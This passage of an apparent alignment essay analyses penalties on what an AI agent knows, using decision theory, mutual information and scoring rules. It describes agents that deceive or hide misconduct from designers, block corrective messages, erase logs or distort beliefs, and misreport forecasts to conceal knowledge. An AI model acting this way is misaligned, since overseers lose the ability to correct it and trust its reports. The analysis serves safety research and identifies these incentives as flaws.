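where p stands for the agent's probabilities, V is its value function, and K measures how well informed those probabilities are. A simple choice for K is the gap between the largest possible entropy and the agent's actual entropy. For the venture, this is 0.693 − H(p) nats, which is zero when the two states seem equally likely and 0.693 when the agent is certain.

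K includes what the agent works out for itself, unlike a penalty on acts of inquiry. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, give the example of a search for a hidden object. An agent that has looked everywhere except one place knows where the object is without having seen it.

To discourage learning, the penalty K must be a convex function of the agent's probabilities, so that evidence that could move them in different directions raises the penalty on average. A penalty proportional to the agent's confidence in one claim wouldn't do this. Suppose a vacuum loses points in proportion to the probability it gives to its owner being out at noon. Evidence might raise or lower that probability, but the posteriors average out to the prior, so looking for evidence wouldn't change the expected penalty.

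### The spoiled crime novel

Good's theorem assumes that payoffs don't depend on what the agent believes. Schwarz's Crime Novel case violates this assumption. A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and can first read a summary of the novel that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know the ending and 2 if she does, while the biography is worth 6. Without the summary, she reads the novel and gets 10. With it, she reads the biography and gets 6, whoever the villain is. The summary is free and accurate, but it leaves her 4 worse off.

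The proof fails at the step where the agent falls back on the act it would have chosen without the signal. A reader who has learned the ending can still pick up the novel, but it is no longer worth 10 to her. Savage remarked that a person is free to ignore an observation, but she can't read the book as if she didn't know the ending.

Schwarz traces the failure to how the proof describes learning. Before reading the summary, the reader can suppose that the butler did it and still expect to enjoy the book, because her enjoyment depends on not knowing who the villain is, rather than on who it is. The summary teaches her both that the butler did it and that she now knows this, but the proof includes only the first. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that reading a novel with a known ending is a different act from reading it without knowing. On that description, the summary takes away her best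 option, so the theorem still doesn't apply.

A belief penalty has this effect on every act, because the more the agent knows about the protected subject, the less each act is worth to it.

### When information has negative net value

At λ = 8, the report from the consultant who is right 80% of the time has these effects:

| Outcome | Probability of good state | Value function | Measured knowledge (nats) | Value after penalty |
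|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.30 | 0 | 0.082 | −0.66 |
| Favourable report | 0.63 | 2.63 | 0.035 | 2.35 |
| Unfavourable report | 0.10 | 0 | 0.375 | −3.00 |

With the report, the agent expects 0.38 × 2.35 + 0.62 × (−3.00) = −0.97. Without it, the agent expects −0.66, so the report has a net value of −0.31. The line joining the two posteriors' points on the penalized value function passes below the function at the prior, so the function isn't convex.

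The original value function is straight except for a bend at 0.5, where the agent's choice changes. Subtracting K makes the straight parts curve downward, so any news too weak to change the agent's decision has negative net value, however small λ is.

Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, study people who find knowing something pleasant or painful in itself. They prove that someone always prefers more information exactly when the utility of their best choice is a convex function of their beliefs, and always prefers less when it is concave. In one example, an agent guesses an unknown state and loses the square of its error, but gains k times the variance of its beliefs, p × (1 − p). With its best guess, its expected utility is (k − 1) × variance. If k is between 0 and 1, the agent dislikes information in itself but still wants as much as possible, because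 the benefit of better guesses outweighs the dislike. If k is above 1, the dislike outweighs the benefit, and the agent wants no information.

The forecaster from the earlier section, who loses 10 times the square of its error, would therefore stop learning at a weight of 10 on variance, whatever its prior, because the penalty is proportional to its gains from learning. Like a penalty on mutual information, a variance penalty wouldn't stop an undecided agent facing the venture from learning.

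Raising λ makes the agent more averse to information everywhere. Lipnowski and Mathevet show that a designer would be right to expect less learning when there are two states, because the more averse agent's best signal need not be more informative. With three or more states, they give a counterexample in which neither agent's best signal is more informative than the other's, so a higher penalty may lead an agent to learn different things instead of simply fewer.

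### Planning with rewards that depend on beliefs

Computer scientists have studied how to plan for objectives like these, though mostly to make agents better informed. They usually model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent acts step by step without seeing the full state of its environment. In the standard version, rewards depend on states and acts, so the expected reward of an act is linear in the agent's probabilities. Araya-López and colleagues let the reward be any function of those probabilities, alone or combined with ordinary payoffs, because in tasks such as surveillance the designer may want certainty for its own sake. They prove that if the reward is convex, the value function stays convex at every step. Many planning methods rely on this convexity because they build the value function from linear functions.

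A belief penalty usually makes the reward concave instead. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, notes that most rewards for staying uncertain are not convex, which limits the use of methods based on convexity. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, avoid this limitation by simulating many possible futures and estimating the agent's beliefs in each. Their planner accepts any reward that depends on beliefs. One use they suggest is a medical or home system that gathers the information it needs while learning little about confidential matters, which is close to what the vacuum's designer wants.

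Molloy proves a limit on how steeply the value function can change as the agent's beliefs change, which helps a planner bound its errors. The limit holds for endless tasks with any discounting, whereas earlier limits required each step to count for less than half as much as the one before. Entropy is too steep near certainty for the proof, but the designer can approximate it as closely as they like with straight lines.

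The reward can also have a threshold. Thomas and colleagues describe an agent in a museum that gets a reward only when it is sufficiently sure where a visitor is. A designer could instead penalize the agent facing the venture only when it is more than 90% sure of either state. If the penalty were large, the agent would choose a signal that moved its probability to 0.1 or 0.9, which carries no penalty and is worth 2, compared with 3 for a perfect signal.

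### When action and belief penalties agree

Suppose the agent faces one decision, learns only from signals it chooses, and receives the penalty once, when it decides. Seeing a signal changes its expected penalized utility by

value of information − λ × expected fall in entropy

The second term equals an action penalty of λ per nat of mutual information, so the break-even weights and the no-learning condition are unchanged.

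The two penalties create different incentives once information can arrive uninvited, or the agent can change its beliefs without observing anything.

### Information the agent didn't ask for

If someone reads the consultant's report aloud in front of the agent, an action penalty doesn't apply and the agent gains 1. Under a belief penalty with λ = 8, the same report lowers its expected score by 0.31, so it would give up to that much to avoid hearing it. It would give up 1.89 to avoid a perfect signal, or 4.89 if it had already made its decision and couldn't use the signal.

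The vacuum with a penalty weight of 50 would leave up to 50 square metres of floor dirty to avoid hearing one unit of useless information about its owners' routine. It might also avoid the information by covering its microphone.

A belief penalty differs from the cost in models of rational inattention, which falls on paying attention. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Optimal Attention Management*, point out that a rationally inattentive agent can ignore some of the information available to it. Such an agent can leave a report unread, so it has no need to block it. An agent under a belief penalty can ignore a report only if it can stop the report from affecting its beliefs.

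People also avoid free information when knowing it would be unpleasant. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews an experiment that offered people tests for two types of herpes. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first type, and 16 percent did so for the second, which most of them considered more serious. The paper also describes less direct methods, such as not paying attention, drawing biased conclusions and forgetting. Another is self-handicapping, in which people spoil their own performance so that the result won't reveal their ability.

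A belief penalty can encourage something similar. Suppose the agent's probability for the good state is 0.6, so entering the venture is worth 2, and the agent will see how the venture turns out. Seeing the outcome would remove 0.673 nats of uncertainty. If λ is 8 and the penalty applies after the outcome, this adds 5.38 to the penalty. That is more than the venture is worth, so the agent stays out even though it expects the venture to succeed. It would enter if it could avoid seeing the outcome. An action penalty would not affect this choice unless the designer had classed entering the venture as an inquiry.

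### Forgetting and the timing of the penalty

An action penalty for a report stays the same if the agent later forgets the report, but forgetting can reduce a belief penalty and so improve the agent's score. Suppose that λ is 8 and the agent has learned that the state is bad, which makes its penalty 5.55. If it erased this knowledge and returned to a probability of 0.3, the penalty would be 0.66 and it would still stay out of the venture, so forgetting would improve its score by 4.89. If the agent had learned that the state is good, it would keep the knowledge long enough to enter, because earning 10 would improve its score more than avoiding the penalty.

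This selective forgetting may not work, because an agent that knows it forgets only bad news can infer from a gap in its memory that the news was bad. Lipnowski and Mathevet make the same point about a doctor who tells a patient only good news, since the patient can interpret silence as bad news. To restore its uncertainty, the agent would also have to erase every sign that it had looked, possibly including logs that its designer relies on.

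People can forget selectively too. In an experiment that Golman and colleagues describe, participants had a chance to exaggerate their scores for money. Those who cheated remembered fewer items from a moral code they had seen earlier, even when the researchers paid people to remember accurately.

If the penalty applies only at an inspection, the agent can learn, act and forget before the inspection. If it applies in every period, the agent has a reason to learn as late as possible. Suppose the agent must decide about the venture in 100 hours, and the penalty is 0.1 per nat per hour. Holding the knowledge from a perfect signal for all 100 hours would add 6.1 to the expected penalty, more than the signal's value of 3. Learning in the last hour and erasing the knowledge after the decision would add only 0.06. The hourly weight would have to be above 4.91, the break-even weight of a perfect signal,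 to deter this.

A penalty in every period does work against knowledge that an agent uses constantly. If a fact about the owners' habits lets the vacuum clean an extra tenth of a square metre a day, its total benefit eventually exceeds any one-time penalty, but a daily penalty above 0.1 would outweigh that benefit for as long as the vacuum remembered the fact. A designer could add a penalty for learning to the daily one, so that repeatedly looking up a fact and erasing it would also lower the score.

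### Departing from Bayes' rule

An agent can also lower its measured knowledge by updating its beliefs less than its evidence supports. Suppose a perfect signal shows that the venture's state is good, but the agent raises its probability of the good state only to 0.51, just enough to make it enter. If the signal shows that the state is bad, it lowers that probability to 0.49. It makes the same choices as an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, so the signal is still worth 3, but its measured knowledge is only 0.0002 nats. At λ = 8, its penalty falls from 5.55 to less than 0.002. Training with a belief penalty would favour a system that did this over one with accurate probabilities.

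Such distortions can change how an agent values further information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers rules that distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way whatever signal produced it. He ranks signals by Blackwell's criterion and evaluates the agent's choices using the correct probabilities. Among these rules, only Bayes' rule ensures that a more informative signal is never worse for any decision and is strictly better for at least one.

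In one of Whitmeyer's examples, an agent underreacts by moving only halfway from its prior to the Bayesian posterior. Its prior for the good state is 0.5, and it can enter a venture that pays 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one. Entering is worthwhile when the probability of the good state is above 0.6. The agent can see either of two signals. The outcomes in each row of the table are equally likely, except that the coarser signal gives good news two-thirds of the time.

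| Signal | Bayesian posteriors | Agent's posteriors | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser | 0 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.625 | 5 |
| Finer | 0, 0.625 and 0.875 | 0.25, 0.56 and 0.69 | 4.58 |

The finer signal splits the good news into weak and strong versions. After the weak version, the agent should enter but stays out, because its own probability is only 0.56. A Bayesian agent would expect 5 from either signal.

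However, Whitmeyer cites earlier proofs that an agent that underreacts is never worse off with some information than with none, because the gains from its correct changes of mind outweigh any mistakes. Overreacting is more dangerous, since it can lead an agent to abandon a safe act for a very harmful one. Training an agent to underreact would therefore make it use information less well without giving it a reason to refuse all information.

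Whitmeyer's result has exceptions. With only two states, an agent can raise every probability below a lower limit to that limit and reduce every probability above an upper limit to that limit. More information then never harms the agent, though some additional information doesn't help. With three or more states, the only continuous rules of this kind that never make more information harmful are Bayes' rule and holding one fixed belief whatever the evidence. Whitmeyer also constructs a rule outside this class that meets both conditions, by making the limits depend on how informative the whole signal is.

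### Agents that must not know their own objective

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes a belief penalty on an agent's knowledge of its own objective. Garcia calls such agents oblivious. Their total utility is

hidden utility − k

where the hidden utility is whatever goal the designers chose, and k is a penalty that grows with the agent's knowledge of that goal. The design has three constraints:

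- The agent cannot examine or change the hidden utility function. It can only submit a possible state of the world and receive a score.
- Once it has chosen an action, it forgets the score. Otherwise, its own choices would gradually teach it the function.
- It cannot delete anything else from its memory by itself, so it can't escape the penalty by forgetting.

The agent could try to infer its objective from its past actions, but the penalty would then be permanent, so Garcia expects it not to. Its main remaining source of information is other people. If it misbehaves, its designers will explain what it did wrong, and the explanation will reveal something about the hidden function. A capable agent should therefore work out what its designers want and do that, so they have no reason to correct it. Garcia argues that this would work for any hidden utility function, even one unrelated to what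 the designers want.

An agent might instead misbehave and hide it. Garcia claims that, unless the agent is certain of success, the designers can always choose a penalty large enough to make honesty the better option. To test this, suppose the hidden utility is 100 for misconduct that escapes correction, 0 for misconduct that the designers correct and 10 for good conduct. If the agent gives misconduct a probability P of escaping correction, good conduct is better when

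100 × P − k × (1 − P) < 10

The middle column of the table gives the value that k must exceed. For the last column, suppose that designers also make mistakes, and that good conduct has a 0.5% chance of leading to an explanation that reveals just as much.

| Agent's confidence that misconduct will escape correction | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if good conduct has a 0.5% chance of correction |
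|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 842 |
| 99% | 8,900 | 17,800 |
| 99.9% | 89,900 | None is enough |

Garcia's claim is correct for any fixed level of confidence below 100%, as long as good conduct never leads to correction, but no single penalty is enough for every level. An agent with a penalty of 8,900 will misbehave once it is more than 99% sure of escaping correction. Garcia expects the method to work better as agents become more intelligent, because they will understand their designers better. They may also become better at deceiving their designers, and each tenfold fall in the chance of correction requires a penalty about ten times as large.

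The last column shows a more serious problem. Once the agent thinks that misconduct is no more likely than good conduct to lead to correction, raising the penalty can't make good conduct more attractive. A larger penalty also gives even a well-behaved agent more reason to stop people from explaining anything to it. With a penalty of 8,900 and a 0.5% chance of a mistaken correction, good conduct is worth 10 − 44.5 = −34.5, so the agent would give up as much as 44.5 to block its designers' messages.

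Garcia acknowledges that the method would fail for an agent certain it could deceive everyone, but considers such certainty unlikely in a world that no agent can fully observe. Garcia also warns that an agent might try to change what its designers want, and leaves that problem open. No experiment has tested the design, and Garcia is unsure whether its constraints could apply to language models.

The design also requires the agent to model its designers in detail, knowledge of a kind that Kumar and Garrabrant would rather a system didn't have. If the hidden utility resembles what the designers want, the agent can infer a lot about it from a good model of them. A penalty on everything the agent could infer would then discourage it from forming the model that is supposed to make it behave well. The designers could avoid this by choosing an unrelated hidden utility, but then the agent would have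 no reason to do what they want apart from the threat of correction. In either case, they would need a way to calculate k from what the agent knows, and Garcia doesn't provide one.

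## Can mutual information measure what an agent knows?

A belief penalty needs a measure of what the agent knows. The measures so far use the agent's own probabilities, which nobody can read off a neural network. A designer could try to avoid using those probabilities by treating the agent as a physical object. Flint examines a proposal that defines an agent's knowledge of some part of the world as the mutual information between that part and the agent's physical state.

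Flint imagines a computer inside a shipping container that uses a camera to search for an object and records where it is. Mutual information depends on how two things vary together, so the designer can't calculate it from a single look inside the container. The designer would have to set up the container many times with the object in different places, and compare the computer's final state with the object's position each time. If the object is equally likely to be in any of 16 places, the mutual information rises from zero to 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, by the end of the search. The designer doesn't need to know how the computer stores the position, or even that it is a computer.

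Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use the same idea to define how much an AI system learns per unit of energy. They write W for the system's weights, memory and beliefs, and Z for whatever differs between one environment and another. The amount that the system learns in an episode is

I(W after; Z | W before)

This is how much someone who already knows the initial state would learn about the environment from the final state. It is never negative, even if the system forgets some things while learning others. Its value depends on what Z includes, so Takahashi and Hayashi make the choice of Z part of the definition of each test. In a knowledge penalty, Z would be the protected subject.

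### Information in the wrong places

Flint rejects the proposal because of two counterexamples. In the first, the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case, and each photon may alter the material slightly. Over time, the case can gain high mutual information with the object's position, although it doesn't know where the object is in any useful sense. In the second, a computer uses an electron microscope to draw a diagram of its own circuits. The computer is learning about itself, but its mutual information with itself is just its entropy, which Flint takes to be constant while it works. Flint concludes that knowledge requires information that is also useful and accessible.

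Some readers of Flint's essay defended the measure. One expected the problem with the case to disappear under coarser measurement, because the marks on the case are microscopic while the computer's record is robust. Another argued that the marks also depend on background light and other unknown influences. Someone uncertain about those influences can't infer much from the marks, so the mutual information should be low.

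Background noise weakens each mark, but a case has a great many marks. Suppose each of 10,000 marks agrees with some yes-or-no fact about the object only 51% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the marks would then be right about 98% of the time. Noise protects the measure only if it affects many marks together or hides the fact completely.

A reader also asked whether some part of the self-studying computer would gain knowledge about the whole. If the designer measures only the mutual information between the computer's memory and its circuits, across computers with different circuits, it rises as the computer builds the diagram. But the designer then has to know which part is the memory, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

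Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested keeping mutual information as a minimal kind of knowledge and building on it. On this view, the case does know where the object is, but the information isn't accessible. Information becomes accessible, relative to a goal, when it makes whatever holds it better at achieving that goal. For example, an event that slightly rearranges a sleeping person's cells leaves information that the person will never use. Flint agreed that knowledge has a lot to do with serving a goal, but replied that someone would then have to define a goal in physical terms.

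### More information can be less useful

As with the lenient consultant, a signal can carry almost as much information as a useful one and still be worth nothing. If one signal is at least as useful as another for every goal, which is Blackwell's criterion, it also carries at least as much mutual information. The reverse doesn't hold. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the signal with far more information is the worse one.

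Their example is abstract, but its numbers fit a repairer who can bring one spare part to a broken robot vacuum. The filter is blocked with probability 3/8, the brush is worn with probability 1/4, and otherwise the vacuum has a fault that neither part can fix. Bringing the right part is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Before choosing a part, the repairer can run one of two tests, each equally likely to give result A or B.

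| Test and result | Filter blocked | Brush worn | Neither part helps | Best part to bring | Chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Filter | 1/2 |
| First test, B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Brush | 1/2 |
| Second test, A | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | Filter | 1/4 |
| Second test, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Either | 1/2 |

Without a test, the repairer brings a filter and expects 3/8. The first test raises this to 1/2, so it is worth 1/8, while the second leaves it unchanged and is worth nothing. Yet the second test carries more information about the fault, 0.454 nats compared with 0.216. Much of that information is about whether either part would help, which doesn't affect the choice between them. A penalty per nat would be more than twice as large for the useless test.

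The first test responds only to whether the brush is worn, and the second is exactly as informative about the brush. Rauh and colleagues also find it paradoxical that the second test is nevertheless worse for some decisions. Flint wrote about the paper while looking for a definition of knowledge, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that there is no real paradox. The tests are equally good for decisions whose payoffs depend only on the brush, but the repairer's payoffs also depend on the filter.

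Shah had a broader objection to defining knowledge by usefulness. Any piece of information serves some conceivable goal, so a definition that allows every goal can't separate relevant information from irrelevant. One could limit the goals or how much the agent can compute, but Shah would then apply the same limits directly to mutual information.

Mutual information also averages over outcomes, so it can be the same for two leaks that carry very different risks. Suppose one leak always reveals the first 8 bits of a random 64-bit password, and another reveals the whole password one time in eight and nothing otherwise. Both give 8 bits of mutual information with the password. But a thief with a single guess has about a one in 72 quadrillion chance of being right after the first leak, and a one in eight chance after the second.

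### Information that appears only in combination

The encryption example from the reader who raised background noise also shows why a designer can't measure an agent's knowledge piece by piece. Suppose the venture's state is coded as 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and a fair coin toss sets a key to 1 or 0. The ciphertext is 0 if the state and the key match, and 1 if they differ. Whatever the state is, the ciphertext is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so on its own it carries no information about the venture, and neither does the key. But an agent with both can work out the state, so together they carry 0.611 nats and are worth 3.

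A designer who measured each file separately would find nothing to penalize. The designer could instead measure what each new file adds to everything the agent already has, which would count all 0.611 nats when the second file arrived. An agent could also spread a fact over 40 parts of its memory in this way. Any 39 of them would then carry no information about the fact, so the designer would have to examine all 40 at once.

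An agent's choices can conceal information in the same way. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) describes an adviser who tells a customer which health insurance plan to buy. In a simple version, one plan covers surgery and the other covers medicines, the customer will need one or the other, and the adviser recommends the plan that covers it. If all combinations of need and coverage are equally likely, the adviser recommends each plan half the time, and knowing only the customer's need or only which plan covers surgery doesn't help predict the recommendation. Anyone who compared the recommendations with health records alone would conclude that the adviser had ignored the customer's health, even though each recommendation carries 0.693 nats of information about health and coverage taken together.

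Engh objects that the usual cost in rational inattention depends only on how much the final recommendation reveals. This cost can be the same whether the adviser had to learn about the customer's health or everyone knew it from the start. Engh's model therefore adds a separate cost for the link between health and coverage that the recommendation reveals.

### How much a sample can prove

Measuring an agent's whole state at once runs into a statistical limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N samples of two variables and returns a safe minimum for their mutual information. "Safe" means that the true value is at least that high with 99% probability, whatever the variables are. They prove that if N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the procedure returns no more than

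2 × ln N + 5

nats, however large the true value is.

| Number of samples | Most that a procedure can guarantee (nats) | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 27 |
| 1 million | 32.6 | 47 |
| 1 billion | 46.4 | 67 |

By this formula, a designer would need about 92 trillion runs to prove that an agent had 100 bits of information about its owners.

The limit exists because a small sample can't distinguish a large set of possibilities from an infinite one. A thousand draws from an infinite set would contain no repeats, and a thousand draws from 70 million equally likely values also contain none more than 99% of the time. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so a safe procedure has to allow for the possibility that the values came from the smaller set.

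The theorem doesn't apply if the designer can make strong assumptions about the variables, and it doesn't rule out estimates that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose training one model to predict the first variable without using the second, training another to predict it from the second, and subtracting the latter model's loss from the former's. They report realistic results on real data. They also found an error in the proof that a well-known neural estimator could give accurate answers from far fewer samples.

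To show that an agent is ignorant of something, a designer needs an upper bound on the mutual information between it and the agent's memory, and data alone can't provide one. Suppose the agent's memory is never in exactly the same state twice. Over many runs, its states might look unrelated to whether its owners are at home. But the data would look the same if a fixed random table matched every possible memory state to the right answer, and then the memory would determine the answer completely. The designer can rule this out only by assuming something about how the agent stores what it knows.

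### Networks that all get the same score

Even the exact mutual information can be uninformative in neural networks. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reviews attempts to measure the mutual information between a network's input and the activity of its inner layers. In a deterministic network, the same input always produces the same activity. With common types of artificial neuron, different inputs also produce at least slightly different activity, so the activity identifies the input exactly. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the input, or is infinite if the input varies continuously, whether the network is trained or has random weights.

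Earlier researchers had nonetheless reported that mutual information rises and then falls during training, as if a network first absorbs its data and then discards what it doesn't need. They had sorted the network's activity into bins before calculating. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that the binning caused these changes, and that the binned estimates tracked how closely the network grouped inputs with the same label.

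Binning is a form of the coarse measurement that Flint's reader suggested, and its result depends on the size of the bins. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.500 when the owners are out and 0.501 when they are at home, and the two cases are equally likely. The exact output carries one bit of information about whether the owners are at home, but the output rounded to one decimal place carries none, even though a later layer could magnify the difference a thousandfold and use it.

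Researchers can also add random noise to every neuron, which makes the mutual information depend on the weights. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that networks with this noise perform about as well as ordinary ones. But the mutual information then also depends on how much noise the designer chooses. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) argues that with continuous inputs, it still mostly reflects the geometry of the network's activity.

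### Why raw data scores at least as high as understanding

By the data processing inequality, no calculation on a set of data can increase its mutual information with anything else. A vacuum's stored video therefore always scores at least as high on mutual information as any model of its owners that the vacuum derives from the video, even though the model is what would worry Flint.

A belief penalty based on mutual information could even encourage what the designer fears, because the vacuum could improve its score by replacing its recordings with an understanding of its owners. Suppose the video carries 1,000 nats about the owners, and the vacuum uses it to build a model that carries the most useful 10. Building the model doesn't increase the penalty, because the video and the model together still carry 1,000 nats. Deleting the video afterwards cuts the penalty by 99%.

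The same rule gives an odd result for AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess and the training procedure are both short, and everything else is computation. So by the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet its weights hold megabytes of information about how to play.

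### Counting what a limited reasoner can use

These results assume a reasoner with unlimited computing power, for whom the video already contains the model and the rules of chess already contain the best moves. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only what a particular kind of reasoner can extract. The designer picks a family of prediction methods, V, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The usable information in X about Y is

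lowest expected loss without X − lowest expected loss with X

where each term uses the best method in V for predicting Y. The loss is logarithmic, as it was for the forecaster whose break-even weight is always 1. Usable information is therefore the value of X to a forecaster who can use only the methods in V. If V contains every possible method, it equals mutual information.

In the encrypted venture, logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score from each input, predicts the state no better with the key and the ciphertext than without them. The two files therefore contain no usable information for that method. A small neural network can check whether the files match, so for it they contain the full 0.611 nats. If someone adds a third file that records whether they match, logistic regression can also extract 0.611 nats. The third file contains nothing new, but computing it created usable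 information for logistic regression.

This repairs several of the faults above. The marks on the computer's case count for little if no method in V can decode them. A vacuum that turns video into a model of its owners raises its measured knowledge, provided that the methods in V can't do the same work. The measure is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if V isn't too complex and its losses are bounded, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. The guarantee limits both overestimates and underestimates, so a designer can show that the methods in V extract almost nothing about a subject from an agent's memory.

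Such a result shows ignorance only relative to V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network can encode a fact in such a complicated form that the total information is high but the usable information is low. If the agent can decode the fact and the methods in V can't, the penalty is too small. If V is more capable than the agent, the penalty also applies to recordings that the agent can't interpret. An agent that keeps improving may start out less capable than V and later decode facts that the methods in V can't.

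Usable information doesn't fix the mismatch between how much information a test gives and how useful that information is. Even a very simple method can read a test with two possible results, so the repairer's tests still score 0.216 and 0.454 nats.

Finzi and colleagues measure something different, the amount of structure that a limited reasoner can find in data. Their measure, epiplexity, considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and selects the one that minimizes

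length of the program + bits needed to record the data with its help

The epiplexity is the length of that program. The second term is the part of the data that still looks random. Pure noise has almost no epiplexity because no program helps predict it, and a simple repeating pattern has little because a short program is enough to predict it.

To test the idea, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of three cellular automata, each of which repeatedly updates a row of cells by a fixed rule. The rules were about equally simple, but one produced data with little structure or randomness, another produced only apparent randomness, and the third produced a lot of structure and some randomness. Epiplexity can therefore grow through computation alone, as it should for AlphaZero.

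A simple estimate of epiplexity adds up how far a model's loss exceeds its final loss over the course of training. A more rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives a value several times smaller, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly. A designer would have to choose a method before setting the weight λ, because the same weight would give very different penalties under the two.

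Takahashi and Hayashi recommend epiplexity when a tester has no access to Z, without assuming that the two measures agree. But epiplexity covers structure of every kind, so a knowledge penalty based on it would no longer target only the protected subject. The system designing a transit network could raise epiplexity as much by learning how trains queue as by learning what its inspectors like. Finzi and colleagues also define a conditional version for only the structure needed to predict one thing from another, such as a label from an image. A designer could use it to measure how much structure a system needs to predict the inspectors' verdicts from the designs it shows them.

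## Can prediction accuracy or behaviour measure what an agent knows?

A designer who can't read an agent's beliefs could test the agent by scoring its predictions or watching what it does. Either test can show that the agent knows something, but not that it doesn't. A penalty based on either test also gives the agent a reason to hide what it knows.

### Scoring forecasts

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a number based on the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters always expect their best score from reporting the probability they hold. Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose the agent facing the venture reports a probability q for the good state, and scores q if the state is good and 1 − q if it is bad. The agent's own probability is 0.3, so it expects an honest report to score 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. It expects a report of 0 to score 0.7, so it has a reason to exaggerate.

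The quadratic rule, which penalizes the squared error, is proper. If the agent's true probability is p and it reports q, its expected squared error is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. The logarithmic rule, which is logarithmic loss with the sign reversed, is also proper, because a dishonest report lowers the expected score by the relative entropy between p and q.

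Forecasting is a decision in which the acts are the possible forecasts and the utility is the score, so Good's theorem implies that a free signal never lowers a forecaster's expected accuracy. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the expected gain is the signal's mutual information, as it was for the gambler. The report from the consultant who is right 80% of the time therefore adds 0.164 to the expected score. It also lowers the expected squared error from 0.210 to 0.143.

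The designer can't always measure mutual information from the agent's answers alone, because a score covers only the questions in the test. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes a buyer of data who wants to predict the sum of two unknown quantities. Data on the sum can cut the variance of the buyer's prediction from 2 to 2/17, while data on the difference leave it at 2, even though they are informative about both quantities. A designer who asked only about the sum would wrongly conclude that a buyer with data on the difference had learned nothing.

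### Why an agent penalized for accuracy gives worse answers

Suppose the designer asks the agent for a forecast before it decides about the venture. The penalty is λ times the amount by which its logarithmic score beats that of a forecast of 0.3, with no reward for doing worse. If λ is 8 and someone offers the agent a perfect signal, it has these options:

| Signal | Report | Expected payoff from the venture | Expected penalty | Total |
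|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept | Honest | 3 | 4.89 | −1.89 |
| Accept | 0.5 if it will enter, otherwise 0.3 | 3 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| Accept | Always 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that always answered honestly would refuse the signal, as the designer intended. But an agent that chooses its answers would accept the signal, act on it and report 0.3 every time. The designer could reject reports that don't fit the agent's actions, since entering makes no sense at a probability of 0.3. The agent could then report 0.5, the lowest probability at which entering is reasonable, and still gain overall.

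A penalty that rewards inaccuracy can encourage learning, because an agent has to know the answer to be sure of getting it wrong. Suppose the agent gains 8 times its squared error. Without the signal, it does best by reporting 1, which is wrong 70% of the time. With a perfect signal, it can be wrong every time, so the signal is worth 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 on top of the 3 it adds to the venture.

No choice of λ fixes this. The penalty depends on the agent's report and the outcome, but not on what the agent believes. Good's theorem therefore applies to the combined choice of a report and an act, and an agent that chooses both never expects to lose by receiving free information. Paying for honesty doesn't help either. If the designer pays w for each unit of the score and charges λ for the same unit, the agent receives

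(w − λ) × score

If w is larger than λ, the agent answers honestly but still gains from learning. If w is smaller, it gains by answering badly. So a penalty on accuracy can deter learning only if the agent answers honestly for some other reason, such as training that makes it honest even when honesty lowers its score.

An accuracy test gives a lower bound on knowledge, because whatever the agent reports, its expected logarithmic score can't beat the best uninformed forecast by more than the mutual information between the state and everything it has observed. A high score over many questions is strong evidence of knowledge, since someone guessing on 20 yes-or-no questions has less than a one in a million chance of getting them all right. The chance of getting them all wrong is equally small, so an agent that wants to seem ignorant should aim for the score that guessing would give. A score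 near that level could come from ignorance or concealment.

### Judging knowledge by what an agent does

An agent that reports 0.3 and then enters the venture reveals by its action that the report was false. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, considers defining knowledge as whatever brings about effective action toward a goal. One example is a computer that must send a message to a satellite but has enough power for only one attempt. As it works out where the satellite is, it becomes more likely to succeed if the satellite is there and more likely to fail if it is anywhere else. Flint describes this as a gradual commitment to particular states of the world.

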